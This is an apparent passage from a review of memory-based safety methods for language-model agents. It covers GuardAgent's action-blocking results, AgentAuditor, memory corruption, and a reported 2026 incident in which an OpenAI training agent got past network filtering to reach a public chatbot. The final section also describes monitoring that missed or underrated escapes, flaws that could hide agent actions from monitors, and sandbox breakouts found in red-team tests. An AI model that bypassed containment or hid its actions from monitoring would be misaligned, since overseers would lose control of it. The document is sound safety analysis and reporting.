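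Unlike Memento, the design by Hatalis and colleagues has a minimum similarity τ for retrieval. If τ is 0.8 and the best match scores 0.7, the agent retrieves nothing. This is close to García and Fernández's distinction between known and unknown states, but their agent hands control to a teacher in unknown states. Hatalis and colleagues instead propose that an agent shift between its cases, step-by-step reasoning and the model's general knowledge according to its confidence in each, and they suggest slower, more careful reasoning where cases are few. Such reasoning may solve an unfamiliar problem, but it comes from the same model whose competence is in doubt.

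The review also gives a rule for deciding which cases to keep:

U = α × novelty + β × effectiveness + γ × generalizability

The agent stores a case only if its score U reaches a threshold δ. For example, δ could be 0.5, with weights of 0.4 for novelty, 0.4 for effectiveness and 0.2 for generalizability. A new kind of accident might score 0.9 for novelty, 0 for effectiveness and 0.5 for generalizability. Its total would be 0.46, so the agent would not store it. A designer who wants to use the memory to help the agent avoid danger would have to score failures differently.

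In another part of the framework, the agent stores the state it expects each plan to produce and compares it with the actual state. If they differ, it looks in a second case base for a suitable new goal. For example, an agent that expected a backup but found an empty folder could stop deleting files and try to restore the missing backup. This would catch some surprises, but only after the action that revealed them. Hatalis and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment in which a game-playing agent of this kind did better than agents that kept their original goal, but they don't test the full framework with a language model.

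### A guard that blocks actions

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate language-model agent that checks another agent's actions and can refuse them. The developer gives GuardAgent written rules, and it receives the user's request and the action the watched agent proposes. It retrieves examples of earlier checks from memory, writes a plan for the new check, turns the plan into a short program and runs it. Depending on the result, GuardAgent allows the action or denies it with a reason.

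The researchers made two sets of tests. In the first, an agent uses ten databases to answer questions about intensive-care patients, and physicians, nurses and administrators are allowed to see different parts of the data. This set has 162 forbidden requests and 154 permitted ones. In the second, which has 100 of each, an agent uses websites for tasks such as booking travel. The second set has six rules, including that a user without a driving licence can't rent a car.

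They compared GuardAgent with a simpler guard, a language model that received the same rules and number of examples but judged each action without writing a program. These counts follow from the percentages they report:

| Guard | Hospital: forbidden, let through | Hospital: permitted, denied | Web: forbidden, let through | Web: permitted, denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simpler guard | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 |
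| GPT-4, GuardAgent | 4 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3, simpler guard | 5 | 0 | 37 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3, GuardAgent | 3 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

GuardAgent was more accurate overall in all four comparisons. But in the hospital tests with GPT-4, it let through four forbidden requests, while the simpler guard let through none. Which guard is better depends on whether a privacy breach or a wrongful refusal does more damage. On the web tasks, GuardAgent with GPT-4 missed one forbidden action in five, too many for a guard that works alone. Its failures mostly involved a rule about films, music and videos, which it often didn't recognize as covering a detailed request.

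Xiang and colleagues also report that GuardAgent never reduced the watched agent's performance on permitted tasks. But the Llama 3.3 version denied eight permitted web actions, and their definition counts a wrongful denial as a loss of performance.

Separating the guard from the agent seems to help. When the researchers instead put the hospital rules into a GPT-4 agent's instructions, the agent refused 147 of the 162 forbidden requests but answered only about 3% of the permitted ones correctly.

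The role of GuardAgent's memory is less clear. The memory started with one hand-made example for the hospital tests and three for the web tasks. GuardAgent retrieved the same number each time, so at first it had no examples to choose between. Accuracy in the hospital tests fell from 98.7% to 90.8% when the researchers removed examples of checking programs, but they also removed some ready-made functions.

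GuardAgent's rules define what is forbidden, and its examples show how to apply them. Unlike García and Fernández's distance rule, GuardAgent therefore can't warn of a danger that nobody wrote down.

### A memory for judging finished records

*AgentAuditor* (2025) uses memory to judge what an agent has already done. It converts records of agents' behaviour into searchable features, then selects representative records and has a language model write out its reasoning about each. When a new record arrives, the system searches for similar records by overall meaning and particular features, and gives the reasoning for those records to the same model as a guide.

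The verdict comes after the action is over, so it can't restore a deleted file, but it could help a developer decide which runs to inspect or which episodes an agent should keep as cases. The same language model writes the stored reasoning and makes the later judgements, which may be a weakness. If the model overlooks a danger in a representative record, it may overlook the same danger in every similar record.

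### When similar words have different consequences

All these memories depend on finding the right past episode. GuardAgent compares texts by Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of single characters that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one text into the other. "Delete the test database" and "Delete the live database" are only four replacements apart, but the first may be routine and the second a disaster. "Remove the copy we use for trials" means much the same as the first request but is far from it by this measure. Embeddings handle rewording better, but they can still place the two deletion requests close together because both are about the same subject.

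The consequences may also depend on something that isn't in the text. A physician and an administrator can ask the same question about a patient when only one of them is entitled to the answer. In Xiang and colleagues' hospital tests, LlamaGuard, a model trained to detect harmful text, caught only 5 of the 162 forbidden requests, because a request for lab results looks harmless. GuardAgent could do better because it also received the user's role and the access rules. For a language-model agent, the missing information may be who is asking or which computer a command will run on, just as it was the wind for the helicopter.

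A learned measure of similarity could help. Memento's network ranks cases by how useful they are rather than how similar they look, and a designer could train the same kind of network to predict harm. But that network would need examples of harm to learn from, as Geibel and Wysotzki's learner did.

Actions are even harder to compare. PI-SRL's agent can explore by slightly changing a stored control setting, but there is no obvious equivalent for a written plan. Changing one character in a command can make it apply to a different folder, and rewriting every sentence of a plan may leave its effect unchanged. Making a language model choose its words less randomly makes its output more predictable, but no closer to a plan known to be safe. The condition for staying in known states therefore can't be applied to language-model agents without a measure of how much two actions differ in effect.

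The agent may also lack a reliable teacher. Memento could label its cases because the benchmark questions had known answers. Outside a benchmark, there may be no one who knows whether a long research report is right, and a person reviewing a large program may overlook a single harmful line. Another language model could act as the teacher, but it may share the agent's blind spots.

Language-model agents can often stop safely, whereas a helicopter will crash if its controller stops acting. If GuardAgent denies a request for a patient's record, the record stays private and nobody has to take over. Refusal is less safe halfway through a job, for example when an agent has deleted the old files but hasn't yet copied the new ones, so a guard should check such a plan before the agent starts it.

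Memories can also be corrupted. A false case may do more damage than a missing one, because the agent treats it as experience and may consult it many times. PI-SRL's cases come only from its teacher and its own flights, whereas a language-model agent may build cases from web pages and messages written by strangers. A designer therefore needs to control what enters the memory and record where each case came from.

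### A training run that reached the internet

Exploration by language-model agents can affect real systems even during training. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run was trying to identify the writer of a blog post and was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it got past the network filtering and sent questions to a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

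The report describes no damage to the chatbot service. The incident matters because OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. OpenAI also said the reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour", but a penalty comes only after the action, as it did for Saunders and colleagues' Atari agents.

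The monitoring caught this case, but slowly. *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a report from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, puts the alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot. A person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services. Its monitoring had underrated some of them, partly because it treated an agent's failure to get the information it sought as a sign that the agent hadn't got out. A judge that checks only whether an agent succeeded can make the same mistake.

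OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the pause from the day of the incident. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the decision to halt training more widely to 25 September or soon after, so the wider halt was shorter. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company says it has fixed.

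Outside checks have been less complete. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, announced on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

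OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a monitoring model can order the stop without waiting for a person. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to the company's frontier research models until it is working again. Any job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case.

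On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose first work covers alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will have less access than employees, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would have the same access.
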